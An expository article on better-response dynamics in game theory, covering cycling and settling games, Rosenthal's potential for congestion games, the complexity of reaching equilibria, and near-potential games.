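# Better-response dynamics in games: when step-by-step improvement by self-interested agents reaches equilibrium

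## Games, improving moves and the meanings of convergence

Better-response dynamics is a model in game theory of how self-interested agents adjust to one another. One agent at a time switches to an option that improves its own position, given what the others are currently doing. The agents do not plan ahead, and they can switch to any option better than their current one, even if it is not the best available. The model suits situations in which people adjust step by step, as when a driver tries another road, a firm raises its output a little, or a web publisher rewrites a page to rank higher in search results.

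Step-by-step improvement may end. If the agents can move freely, it ends at a Nash equilibrium, a point that no agent can improve on alone. It may also go on forever, with the agents cycling through the same few positions. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described potential games, a class in which improvement always ends. Much of the later work concerns games outside that class and agents who cannot move freely.

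### Players, responses and equilibria

A game consists of players numbered $1$ to $n$, and a set $X_i$ of actions and a utility function $u_i$ for each player $i$. A profile $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ lists one action per player, and the number $u_i(x)$ measures how good that profile is for player $i$. We write $x_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except player $i$. An action set can be finite, like a choice among three roads, or continuous, like a quantity of output.

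A better response is a change of action that raises the mover's own utility while everyone else stays put. In symbols, $x_i'$ is a better response for player $i$ at the profile $x$ if

$$u_i(x_i', x_{-i}) > u_i(x_i, x_{-i}).$$

A best response gives the mover the highest utility available against the others' current actions. A better response only has to raise the mover's utility, or as Garrido-Merchán (2026) puts it in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, "Only go uphill, not necessarily to the top". Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, assume better responses because the assumption does not specify how much a move must improve utility or which player makes it. A proof that every sequence of better responses ends therefore covers players who always pick the best response, players who pick the first improvement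 they notice, and any mixture of the two.

A pure Nash equilibrium is a profile of definite actions from which no player has a better response. Players may also randomise by choosing a mixed action, which assigns a probability to each of their actions. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, no player can raise their expected utility by changing only their own mixed action. Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, though many have no pure one. For continuous actions, *Robust equilibria in continuous games* (2025) gives the standard result that an equilibrium exists if each action set is closed, bounded and convex and each player's utility is concave in their own action, meaning that its graph never curves upwards.

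Because the cases that follow are about what agents actually do, most of them concern pure equilibria. Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023) add a practical reason in *The Search for Stability*, which studies web search. Under a mixed equilibrium, the designer of a search engine cannot predict which documents publishers will post.

With continuous actions, improvement can also go on forever without repeating a profile. Suppose a player starts at distance 1 from their best point, loses utility equal to their distance from it, and halves that distance with every move. Each move is a better response, but the player never reaches the best point. Theorists deal with this by ignoring small gains. An epsilon-better response raises the player's utility by more than a fixed threshold $\varepsilon$, and an epsilon-equilibrium is a profile from which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing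 only their own action. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the ordinary definitions of better response and Nash equilibrium.

An improvement path is a sequence of profiles in which one player at a time makes a better response. As *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018) points out, a finite game has finitely many profiles, so an improvement path that never ends must contain a cycle. A game in which every improvement path ends has the finite improvement property.

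### A game that cycles and a game that settles

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The row player wins a penny if the sides match, and the column player wins it if they differ. Each cell below gives the row player's utility first.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Both coins start on heads. The column player is losing and switches to tails, gaining 2. Now the row player is losing and also switches to tails. The column player returns to heads, and then the row player does too, which brings them back to where they started after four moves. At each of the four profiles, exactly one player has a better response, so no choice of who moves can break the cycle. Because each player has only two actions, every better response is also a best response, so restricting players to best responses would produce the same cycle.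 The game has no pure equilibrium, only a mixed one in which each player shows heads half the time.

A coordination game behaves quite differently. Garrido-Merchán uses one in which both players receive the same payoff.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

From either mismatched profile, a single better response produces a match, and from a match neither player gains by moving alone, so every improvement path ends within one move. The equilibrium it reaches depends on who moves. If the row player is on A and the column player is on B, a move by the column player leads to the equilibrium worth 3, and a move by the row player leads to the one worth 1. Once both play B, they stay there, although both would prefer the equilibrium at A.

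*Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* (Milchtaich, 2026) represents a game as a graph with a point for each profile and an arrow for each better response. The pure equilibria are exactly the points with no outgoing arrow. In matching pennies, the four arrows form a cycle. The coordination game has two points with no outgoing arrow, each with two incoming arrows.

A game is weakly acyclic if, from every profile, at least one improvement path leads to a pure Nash equilibrium, even if other paths cycle. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) contains an example that adds a third action, E, to matching pennies. E pays −0.5 to whoever plays it, and an opponent who still shows a coin gets −1. A player who is losing at pennies can move to E and raise their payoff from −1 to −0.5. The opponent, now getting −1, can do the same, and both playing E is an equilibrium.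 The original cycle remains, though, and players who make only best responses never leave it, because a losing player gets +1 by turning the coin over and only −0.5 by moving to E. The game is therefore weakly acyclic under better responses but not under best responses. *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (2011) notes that any game that is weakly acyclic under best responses is also weakly acyclic under better responses, and that the converse fails.

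No cycle can occur in a game that has either of two kinds of potential, each a single function of the whole profile. Whenever one player changes strategy, an exact potential changes by the same amount as that player's utility. In the coordination game, the common payoff is an exact potential. A generalized ordinal potential only has to rise, by any amount, whenever a player makes a better response. The example of drivers choosing routes shows why improvement must stop in a game with a potential.

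### Three choices that fix a dynamic

How play unfolds depends on the game and on the modeller's choices about which moves the players can make, who moves when, and how large a step is.

Under the most permissive rule, a player may jump to any action in $X_i$ that gains enough:

$$x_i^{t+1} \in \{\, y \in X_i : u_i(y, x_{-i}^t) > u_i(x^t) + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, and the process stops if this set is empty for every player. A more limited agent has a finite set $D$ of directions and a finite set $S$ of step sizes. The move is then

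$$x_i^{t+1} = x_i^t + s\,d, \qquad s \in S,\ d \in D,$$

provided that the new action lies in $X_i$ and gains more than $\varepsilon$. Madmon and colleagues simulate publishers this way. Their program draws one publisher at random from those who can gain more than $\varepsilon$, and that publisher takes the most profitable combination of direction and step on the list, so the move is a best response within the list and often only a better response within the full action set.

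Gradient play works without a list. The gradient of $u_i$ with respect to player $i$'s own action, written $\nabla_{x_i} u_i$, points in the direction in which that player's utility rises fastest, and its length measures how steep the rise is. Each player shifts their action along it by an amount set by the step size $\eta$. The shift may carry the action outside the allowed set, so the rule that *The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning* (2021) sets out ends with a projection back to the nearest allowed point:

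$$x_i^{t+1} = \operatorname{proj}_{X_i}\!\left( x_i^t + \eta\, \nabla_{x_i} u_i(x^t) \right).$$

For example, a player might be at 0.95 when the allowed actions run from 0 to 1. With a gradient of 2 and a step size of 0.1, the raw step reaches 1.15, and the projection returns the player to 1. This rule does not check whether utility has gone up. A gradient step is a better response only if it is short enough and the other players do not change their actions.

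Players often change their strategies at the same time. Dekel and colleagues and Madmon and colleagues both define their dynamics with a single mover at each step, whereas the agents in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) all update at once. If the row player in the coordination game starts on A and the column player on B, and each switches to match the other at the same moment, they end up mismatched again and repeat the swap forever. If they moved one at a time, they would reach equilibrium after a single move. Madmon and colleagues write that convergence of every better-response sequence ensures the convergence of any real-life dynamics. That claim is too strong for publishers who revise their pages simultaneously, unless the game has some further property that makes simultaneous updates converge.

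Step size matters even with one player. If the player's utility is $-(x-0.5)^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1, a gradient step with step size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the best point, 0.5, by $1 - 2\eta$. If that factor is negative, the player overshoots to the other side. With $\eta = 0.25$ the distance halves each time. With $\eta = 1$ a player who starts at 0.4 alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 forever. With $\eta = 1.5$ the swings grow until the projection limits them to the interval, and the player then jumps between 0 and 1. Some papers, such as *Robust equilibria in continuous games*, keep $\eta$ constant, while others shrink it as the steps accumulate so that overshooting dies out.

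### What "converges" can mean

Researchers use the word for at least five different outcomes.

1. The process stops: after some step, nobody moves again.
2. It stops at a true equilibrium: no action in the full set $X_i$, listed or not, would gain any player more than $\varepsilon$.
3. It stops at a restricted equilibrium: no player can gain more than the threshold by any move the rules allow, though a forbidden move might gain more.
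4. The last iterate, the profile actually being played at the latest step, approaches a limit, perhaps without ever reaching it.
5. Only the average of all the profiles played so far, $\bar{x}^T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x^t$, approaches a limit.

When players may choose any action, a better-response process that stops has reached a true epsilon-equilibrium by definition. When they can choose from only a few moves, the process can stop elsewhere. Suppose a player is at 0.4, gets less utility the farther they are from 0.5, and can move only 0.25 to the left or right. Both moves land farther from 0.5, so the player stays put, although a step of 0.1 would reach the best point. Madmon and colleagues say they count a simulation as converged when it reaches an epsilon-equilibrium "under the discreteness constraints", and some of their runs stop in the first round only because the trailing publisher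 cannot overtake the leader in a single step. Not all limits on movement have this effect. Milchtaich's priority rules forbid some improvements but always leave at least one available at any profile that is not an equilibrium, so every stopping point is a true equilibrium.

Gradient play can also stop at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. The gradient is zero at a local maximum of a player's utility as well as at the global one, so players may stop at what *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* defines as a local Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain from a sufficiently small change in their own action but might gain from a large one. If each utility is concave in the player's own action, every local maximum is global, so every local Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

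Even when gradient play converges, it often never stops moving. The player with $\eta = 0.25$, for example, keeps getting closer to 0.5 forever. We can still ask how fast such a method converges. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, say that a method has last-iterate rate $f(T)$ if the profile at every step $T$ is an $f(T)$-equilibrium, where $f(T)$ shrinks to zero. Given a tolerance $\varepsilon$, we can use this rate to calculate how many steps are enough to reach an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

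Convergence of the average is a much weaker property. In the matching pennies cycle, each player shows heads in two of the four profiles, so each player's average approaches one half, which is the mixed equilibrium, even though one player has a reason to switch at every step. Garrido-Merchán runs a related rule, fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the frequencies of the other's past actions. After 20,000 steps of matching pennies, both players had shown heads with frequency 0.5025, yet the action played at any given step was as exploitable as an action in that game can be. In the coordination game, the same rule settled on A, with frequency 0.99997. Even when players randomise, the probabilities they use from day to day need not settle just because their time average does, as *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) points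 out.

The average may also settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. The two players who keep missing each other in the coordination game spend half their time on each action. If each randomised evenly, the other would earn 1.5 from A and 0.5 from B, and would abandon the even mix at once. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average is guaranteed to approach equilibrium under a wide family of learning rules, including some forms of gradient play. The average can therefore be used to compute an equilibrium of such a game, but not to predict what the players will do next. According to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), research on zero-sum games has gradually moved from the average to the last iterate.

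A still weaker result concerns payoffs alone. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (2013) studies two players with two actions each who follow their gradients with shrinking steps. Either their strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, or the strategies never settle and only the average payoffs approach those of some equilibrium.

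## Drivers choosing routes one at a time

Road traffic is the standard example of a game in which step-by-step improvement always ends. The economist Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that it ends in every congestion game. In a congestion game each player chooses a set of shared resources, and the cost of a resource depends on how many players chose it. For drivers the resources are roads and each action is a route. Road $e$ has a delay $d_e(k)$ that depends only on the number $k$ of drivers on it. If $f_x(e)$ drivers use road $e$ in the profile $x$, driver $i$ pays the sum of the delays along their route:

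$$c_i(x) = \sum_{e \in x_i} d_e\big(f_x(e)\big).$$

A driver's utility is $-c_i$, so a better response is a switch to a route that is quicker given where everyone else is driving.

### Rosenthal's potential

Suppose three drivers can each take road A or road B. With $k$ drivers, A takes $k$ minutes and B takes $2k$. All three start on A, so each trip takes 3 minutes. One driver switches to B and, alone there, takes 2 minutes. The two left on A now also take 2 minutes each. Either of them would take 4 minutes after switching to B, and the driver on B would take 3 after switching back to A. Nobody has a better response, so play stops after one move.

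Rosenthal's potential is a single number for the whole traffic pattern. For each road, add up the delays at loads 1, 2, 3 and so on up to the current load, and then add the results for all the roads:

$$\Phi(x) = \sum_{e} \sum_{k=1}^{f_x(e)} d_e(k).$$

With everyone on A this gives $1+2+3 = 6$. After the switch, road A contributes $1+2$ and road B contributes 2, for a total of 5. The potential has fallen by 1, which is exactly what the driver saved. The same match holds for every possible switch in this game:

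| Drivers on A | Drivers on B | Cost on A | Cost on B | $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | – | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0 | 3 | – | 6 | 12 |

If all three start on B, for example, the first driver to leave lowers their cost from 6 to 1, and the potential drops from 12 to 7. The second lowers their cost from 4 to 2, and the potential drops from 7 to 5.

To see why the match is exact in any congestion game, follow one driver who switches from route $x_i$ to route $x_i'$. Roads that lie on both routes keep the same load. On each road the driver leaves, the sum loses its last term, $d_e(f_x(e))$, which is the delay the driver was paying there. On each road the driver joins, the sum gains a new last term, $d_e(f_x(e)+1)$, which is the delay the driver will now pay. Therefore

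$$\Phi(x') - \Phi(x) = \sum_{e \in x_i' \setminus x_i} d_e\big(f_x(e)+1\big) - \sum_{e \in x_i \setminus x_i'} d_e\big(f_x(e)\big) = c_i(x') - c_i(x).$$

Since utility is minus cost, $-\Phi$ is an exact potential. The argument does not require delays to rise with load, so it also covers resources whose cost to each user falls as more people share them.

Routes can also overlap. *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) gives an example in which three drivers travel from S to T through a network with two junctions, X and Y.

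| Road | 1 driver | 2 drivers | 3 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to X | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| X to T | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| S to Y | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Y to T | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Driver 1 goes S–X–Y–T, driver 2 goes S–X–T and driver 3 goes S–Y–T. Their costs are 9, 5 and 9, and the potential is 18. Switching to S–X–T cuts driver 3's cost by 1 and lowers the potential to 17. The switch also raises driver 2's cost from 5 to 8 and lowers driver 1's from 9 to 7, but the potential changes only by the change in the mover's own cost. Driver 1 is now alone on the road from Y to T and can switch to S–Y–T, which cuts their cost from 7 to 5 and the potential from 17 to 15. The other two drivers now have costs of 6 each, and no one can improve further.

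The potential differs from the total travel time, which a better response can leave unchanged, as Driver 3's move did at 23, or even increase. Suppose one driver is alone on a road with delay $2k$ and another is on a road that always takes 5 minutes. If the second driver joins the first, the second driver's time falls from 5 minutes to 4, but the first driver's rises from 2 to 4, so the total rises from 7 to 8. The potential falls from 7 to 6. Fabrikant and colleagues remark that Rosenthal's function has no natural interpretation as social welfare and "just accurately absorbs progress".

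The terms cancel because all drivers face the same delay on a given road and because they move one at a time. In congestion games with player-specific costs, delays on the same road can differ between drivers. If all three drivers on A switched to B together, each would face a delay of 6 instead of the 2 they expected.

Every congestion game has an exact potential, and Monderer and Shapley proved that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to a congestion game.

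### Why improvement ends, and when a potential must exist

Monderer and Shapley also proved that every finite game with a potential has the finite improvement property. The potential $P$ is a function of the profile that rises at every better response, so an improvement path can never return to a profile it has left. A finite game has finitely many profiles, so the path must end, and it can end only at a pure Nash equilibrium. The lecture slides *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) state the resulting bound that an improvement path is no longer than the number of profiles.

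The proof uses only the fact that $P$ rises, so a generalized ordinal potential is enough. Fabrikant and colleagues give the example of the party affiliation game, in which each of $n$ people chooses a party, $s_i = -1$ or $+1$. A symmetric weight $w_{ij}$ is positive if $i$ and $j$ are friends and negative if they are enemies. Person $i$'s payoff is the sign of $\sum_j w_{ij} s_i s_j$, so people are happy when, on balance, they are with their friends and apart from their enemies. The sum of $w_{ij}s_is_j$ over all pairs rises whenever an unhappy person changes party and becomes happy, so it is a generalized ordinal potential. It is not an exact potential, because the person's own payoff always rises by 2, from $-1$ to $+1$, while the sum can rise by any positive amount.

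The converse is also true: a finite game with the finite improvement property always has a generalized ordinal potential. To prove it, let $L(x)$ be the number of moves in the longest improvement path that starts at $x$. This number is finite, because a path that repeated a profile could go round the same loop forever, and the finite improvement property rules that out. Now suppose a better response leads from $x$ to $y$. Putting that move in front of the longest path from $y$ gives a path from $x$ that is one move longer, so

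$$L(x) \ge L(y) + 1.$$

So $-L$ rises at every better response, as a generalized ordinal potential must. In the two-road example, $-L$ is $-2$ when all three drivers are on B, $-1$ when all three are on A or when two are on B, and 0 at equilibrium. Each move saves the driver who makes it 5, 2 or 1 minutes, but always raises $-L$ by 1.

In a finite game, then, improvement always ends exactly when some potential exists. This equivalence has limited practical use, because computing $L$ means working out where every path leads. Fabrikant and colleagues point out that when improvement always ends, a potential can be built from the ordering of the profiles, but computing it seems to take exponential time. Rosenthal's formula, by contrast, requires only the current load on each road.

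### Continuous actions and the step count

If an action is a quantity, such as the share of its trucks that a haulage company sends over a bridge, there are infinitely many profiles, so players can keep improving forever without repeating one. The process must still end if the game has a bounded exact potential and players ignore gains below some fixed size.

Let $P$ be an exact potential whose values all lie between $P_{\min}$ and $P_{\max}$, and suppose that players make only epsilon-better responses for some $\varepsilon > 0$. Each move raises the mover's utility by more than $\varepsilon$, so it raises $P$ by more than $\varepsilon$ as well. After $m$ moves, $P$ has risen by more than $m\varepsilon$. It cannot have risen by more than its whole range, so

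$$m < \frac{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}{\varepsilon}.$$

The bound holds regardless of which players move or in what order. If players may choose any action, play stops at an epsilon-equilibrium, so such a game has an epsilon-equilibrium for every positive $\varepsilon$, but it may have no Nash equilibrium. For example, if one player chooses a number $x$ from 0 up to but not including 1 and receives utility $x$, that player can always do better by choosing a larger number. *Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games* (Voorneveld, 1996) studies when such games have exact equilibria and when they have only approximate ones.

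The bound on the number of steps requires an exact potential. A generalized ordinal potential also rises at each move, but the increases may shrink towards zero even if every mover gains more than $\varepsilon$.

Without a threshold, improvements can go on forever without converging to an equilibrium. Suppose the haulage company earns $x$ if it sends a share $x$ of its trucks over the bridge, with $x$ anywhere from 0 to 1, so its best choice is 1. It starts at 0 and moves to $1/4$, then $3/8$, then $7/16$, each time covering half the remaining distance to $1/2$. Every move is a better response, but the moves never end and the share approaches $1/2$, where the company earns half what it could. The potential here is $x$, which is bounded and rises at every step.

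A threshold of 0.1 prevents this. The first two moves gain 0.25 and 0.125, but the third would gain only 0.0625, so the company has to find a larger improvement, which it can do while its share is below 0.9. The potential's range is 1, so the company makes fewer than ten moves in all.

### Forbidding some moves

A potential rises at every better response, so it still rises when only some of them are allowed. Forbidding moves therefore cannot create a cycle, and the bound of $(P_{\max} - P_{\min})/\varepsilon$ steps still holds. Weak acyclicity does not guarantee that play can still reach equilibrium when some moves are forbidden. In the version of matching pennies with a third action, for example, allowing only best responses removes the one move out of the cycle.

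The rules may still stop play too early, at a restricted equilibrium, as happened to the player at 0.4 who could move only 0.25 to the left or right. A ban on certain roads instead shrinks the drivers' action sets. Ackermann and Skopalik (2010), in *Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria in Network Congestion Games*, consider networks that ban trucks from narrow roads or slow vehicles from the freeway. If drivers can switch freely among the routes still open to them, play stops at a true equilibrium of the game with the bans in place.

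### How long it can take

Thirty drivers with two routes each have over a billion possible profiles, and a path that never repeats a profile could still visit a large share of them. If all delays are nonnegative integers, every better response lowers Rosenthal's potential by at least 1, so the number of moves cannot exceed the potential's starting value. That value can be enormous even when the game's description is short, since a delay of $10^{30}$ takes only 31 digits to write. Computer scientists therefore ask whether the number of moves is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the game's description, or exponential.

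Fabrikant and colleagues showed that some congestion games have starting profiles from which every improvement path to any equilibrium is exponentially long. Even a coordinator who chose which player moved and how at each step could not avoid this. The result concerns the graph of profiles and better responses, and it does not depend on any unproved assumption about what computers can do.

A computer that sees the whole network might still find an equilibrium without following the drivers' moves. To measure how hard that is, researchers use the class PLS, short for polynomial local search. A problem in PLS asks for a local optimum, meaning a solution with no better neighbour. It must come with three fast procedures:

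- one that produces some starting solution;
- one that computes the value of any solution;
- one that either finds a better neighbour of a given solution or confirms that there is none.

"Fast" means in polynomial time. Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is in the class PLS (polynomial local search). In this local search problem, the solutions are the action profiles, the value of each profile is its Rosenthal potential, and two profiles are neighbours if they differ in one player's action.

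A problem in PLS is PLS-complete if every other problem in PLS translates into it. The translation turns any instance of the other problem into an instance of this one, and each local optimum of the new instance back into a local optimum of the original. A polynomial-time method for one PLS-complete problem would therefore solve every problem in PLS. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete for congestion games in general, for symmetric ones (in which all players have the same actions), and for road networks whose drivers have different origins and destinations.

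The proof for the general case starts from a logic problem that Schäffer and Yannakakis had already proved PLS-complete. The problem has true-or-false variables and weighted clauses of three variables each. A clause fails if its three variables all have the same value. The task is to find an assignment where flipping one variable never reduces the total weight of failed clauses.

This becomes a congestion game if each variable is a player and each clause $c$ has two resources, $e_c$ and $e_c'$. A player who chooses "true" uses $e_c$ for every clause that contains their variable, and a player who chooses "false" uses $e_c'$ for the same clauses. The cost of a resource is zero with one or two users and the clause's weight with three. A player's cost is then the total weight of the failed clauses that contain their variable, and Rosenthal's potential is the total weight of all failed clauses.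 The game's pure equilibria are the assignments that no single flip can improve.

*The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* also shows that finding an equilibrium that players could reach from a given starting profile is PSPACE-complete. This problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit.

Finding an equilibrium of a network congestion game remains PLS-complete even when every delay is linear in the load, according to *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2020).

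When all drivers share an origin and a destination, an equilibrium can be computed quickly even if improvement paths are long. The algorithm of Fabrikant and colleagues replaces each road $e$ with $n$ parallel lanes, where $n$ is the number of drivers. Each lane holds one driver, and the lanes have delays $d_e(1), d_e(2), \dots, d_e(n)$. A flow of $n$ drivers with the least total delay in this new network fills each road's lanes in order of delay, so its total delay equals the minimum of Rosenthal's potential. Any minimum of the potential is an equilibrium, and standard methods for minimum-cost flow find this one in polynomial time.

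Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006) proved in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games* that in some of these networks, every sequence of best responses from certain starting profiles is exponentially long. A traffic authority could compute an equilibrium overnight that drivers would not reach in any realistic time by switching to their quickest routes one at a time.

### Structures with short paths

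Ackermann and colleagues also worked out which action sets keep best-response paths short. Each player's actions must form the bases of a matroid. This means that for any two of the player's actions $X$ and $Y$, the player can replace any resource in $X$ but not in $Y$ with one from $Y$ and still have an allowed action. Choosing one of several parallel roads satisfies the condition, as does choosing any three of ten servers, or choosing links that connect all the points of a network without forming a loop.

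In these games, players reach a pure equilibrium after at most $n^2 \cdot m \cdot r$ best responses, where $n$ is the number of players, $m$ the number of resources and $r$ the largest number of resources in any action. For a thousand drivers choosing among ten parallel roads, the bound is ten million, although the game has $10^{1000}$ strategy profiles.

The proof replaces delays with their ranks. Across all resources and loads, there are at most $nm$ possible delays, so ranking them in increasing order gives each a rank between 1 and $nm$, however large the delays are. Because of the matroid condition, we can pair each resource that a best response drops with one that it adds, so that no added resource has a higher delay than the one it replaces and at least one has a lower delay. A lower delay has a lower rank, so the move also lowers the player's cost in ranks. Rosenthal's potential,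 computed with ranks instead of delays, is a sum of at most $nr$ terms, each at most $nm$, and every best response lowers it by at least 1.

With parallel roads, every better response is a switch to a faster road, so the bound applies to every improvement path. It applies only to best responses when an action can include more than one road, because a better response may then combine a swap that helps with one that hurts.

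The rank argument fails if a player can replace one resource with two, as drivers on most road networks can. Suppose a driver switches from a road with a delay of 5 minutes to two roads with delays of 2 minutes each, saving 1 minute. If 2 and 5 are the only delays in the game, their ranks are 1 and 2. The sum of the driver's ranks is 2 both before and after the switch, so it does not fall even though the driver saves time.

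Ackermann and colleagues showed that trades of this kind are enough to produce exponentially long paths. They built a congestion game that works as a binary counter. Groups of players represent the $b$ digits, and a sequence of best responses counts from 0 to $2^b - 1$. A similar game exists for any type of action set that fails the matroid condition once we remove actions that only add resources to another action. The construction lets the designer choose freely which resources the players share, so a particular road network may still have short paths. It also proves only that one path is long, whereas every path is long in the examples of Fabrikant and colleagues.

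Reaching an equilibrium quickly does not guarantee that it is a good one. When players build loop-free connecting networks, best responses reach an equilibrium in polynomial time, but Ackermann and colleagues also prove that computing the equilibrium with the lowest total delay is NP-hard.

### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

Drivers may not bother to switch for a tiny saving. If they switch only when they save at least $\varepsilon$, they take at most $(P_{\max} - P_{\min})/\varepsilon$ steps, but this bound can still be very large when delays are huge, because the range of the potential is then huge too. Researchers therefore often use a relative threshold $\rho$, where a driver switches only if it cuts their delay by more than a fraction $\rho$. A profile is an approximate equilibrium in this sense if no driver can save more than that fraction by switching.

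Chien and Sinclair, in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, proved that play reaches such a profile quickly under two conditions. The game must be symmetric, and one extra user may multiply the delay on a resource by at most a factor $\alpha$, which they call the bounded jump condition. If the player with the largest relative saving always moves next, and no player's cost ever exceeds $C$, the number of moves is at most

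$$\left\lceil \frac{n\alpha}{\rho} \log(nC) \right\rceil.$$

With a thousand drivers, $\alpha = 2$, $\rho = 0.1$ and $C$ equal to one million, that is about 414,000 moves.

The proof uses the fact that any player can copy any other player's route. When a player moves to a new route, every other player could have moved there instead, at a cost at most $\alpha$ times the mover's new cost. Since the mover had the largest relative saving, no other player's cost before the move can exceed $\alpha$ times the mover's. Rosenthal's potential is at most the sum of all $n$ players' costs, so the mover's cost is at least a fraction $1/(\alpha n)$ of the potential. The move reduces that cost by more than a fraction $\rho$, so it reduces the potential by more than a fraction $\rho/(\alpha n)$. At that rate, the potential would fall below 1 within a number of moves proportional to the logarithm of its starting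 value.

The choice of mover is not critical. If every player gets a chance to move at least once in every $T$ steps, in any order at all, play still settles in polynomial time, within

$$\left\lceil \frac{n(\alpha+1)}{\rho(1-\rho)} \log(nC) \right\rceil T$$

steps. Chien and Sinclair also let players have different thresholds. A tolerant player can then want to move only a polynomial number of times, however restless the others are. Even so, the last of those occasions may come after exponentially many moves by the others.

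Finding an exact equilibrium in the same class of games is still PLS-complete when $\alpha = 2$, and the shortest path to one can be exponentially long. Chien and Sinclair prove this by adding a constant to the delays in the clause game, and they note that this change can greatly affect approximate equilibria. If we add an hour to every route, the same switches still save time. But a 5-minute saving that was a quarter of a 20-minute trip is now about 6% of an 80-minute trip, so a driver with a 10% threshold will ignore it.

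Fast convergence is no longer guaranteed without symmetry. Skopalik and Vöcking proved in *Inapproximability of Congestion Games* that for every $n$, some congestion game with $n$ players has a starting profile from which every sequence of improvement steps to an approximate equilibrium is exponentially long. *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* (2008) adds that this happens even under the bounded jump condition, so Chien and Sinclair's theorem requires symmetry. In an asymmetric game, a driver with a long delay may be unable to copy the route another driver has just found, and drivers with short delays can keep switching routes for a long time without lowering the potential much.

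Skopalik and Vöcking's second result applies to any method of computing an approximate equilibrium. It shows that finding a profile in which no player can cut their cost by a given factor is PLS-complete, for any polynomial-time computable factor above 1. Every problem in PLS has a fast method for finding an approximate local optimum. Applied to Rosenthal's potential, that method finds a profile from which no single switch lowers the potential by more than a small fraction. But the profile may still be far from an equilibrium, because in a city with a million drivers, one driver could halve their commute and barely change the potential.

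Approximate equilibria are easier to find when delays are simple. *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* gives a polynomial-time algorithm that, for linear delays, finds routes such that no driver can cut their travel time by more than a factor slightly above 2 by switching routes alone.

In the table below, the results on the number of moves hold unconditionally. A "PLS-complete" problem has no fast solution method, assuming that at least one problem in PLS has none.

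| Game and goal | Moves that players may need | Computing such a profile by any method |
|---|---|---|
| Matroid actions, exact equilibrium | At most $n^2mr$ best responses | Polynomial time |
| Road network, shared origin and destination, exact equilibrium | Exponentially many best responses from some starts | Polynomial time |
| Road network, different origins and destinations, exact equilibrium | Exponentially many from some starts | PLS-complete |
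| Symmetric game with bounded jumps, approximate equilibrium | Polynomially many | Polynomial time |
| Any congestion game, approximate equilibrium | Exponentially many from some starts, even with bounded jumps | PLS-complete |

### Games close to a potential game

Real drivers respond to congestion differently, and small differences can leave the game without an exact potential. In *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011) study the extent to which the dynamics still converge.

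The distance $\delta$ between two games with the same players and actions can be defined by how much a player gains from switching actions while the others keep theirs. It is the largest difference between this gain in one game and in the other, over all profiles and all switches by a single player. Adding a fixed bonus to every payoff leaves all gains the same, so the distance between the original game and the new one is zero. Finding the exact potential game nearest to a given game is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods can solve efficiently.

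Suppose a finite game has $h$ profiles and lies within distance $\delta$ of an exact potential game. At each step, chance picks a player, everyone having some probability of being picked, and that player makes a better response if there is one. Candogan and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, after some finite time every profile played is an epsilon-equilibrium with

$$\varepsilon = \delta h.$$

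Play may go on cycling, but only among profiles from which nobody could gain more than $\delta h$.

The proof uses the fact that random play on finitely many profiles eventually enters a set that it never leaves and in which it can reach any profile from any other. If the set contains only one profile, that profile is a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, let $a$ be the gain from any better response at a profile in the set. Play can then return to that profile, completing a loop of at most $h$ better responses. In the nearby potential game, the gains around the loop add up to zero because the potential returns to its starting value. Each gain in the actual game is at most $\delta$ larger than its counterpart, so the actual gains add up to at most $\delta h$. None of them is negative, so $a$ is also at most $\delta h$.

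The theorem requires the game to be close to an exact potential game. Another example shows that being close to a game in which improvement always ends is not enough. Let $\theta$ be a tiny positive number.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | $\pm\theta$, 2 |

With $+\theta$ in the last cell, every improvement path ends with both players on B. With $-\theta$, the row player prefers to leave that cell, and play cycles through all four profiles. The gains around the cycle are 1, 2, $\theta$ and 1, which add up to $4+\theta$. In an exact potential game they would add up to zero, so the nearest exact potential game is at distance $(4+\theta)/4$, slightly more than 1. The $+\theta$ version is almost as far from any exact potential game. It has the finite improvement property, and so a generalized ordinal potential, but a small change in payoffs can remove both.

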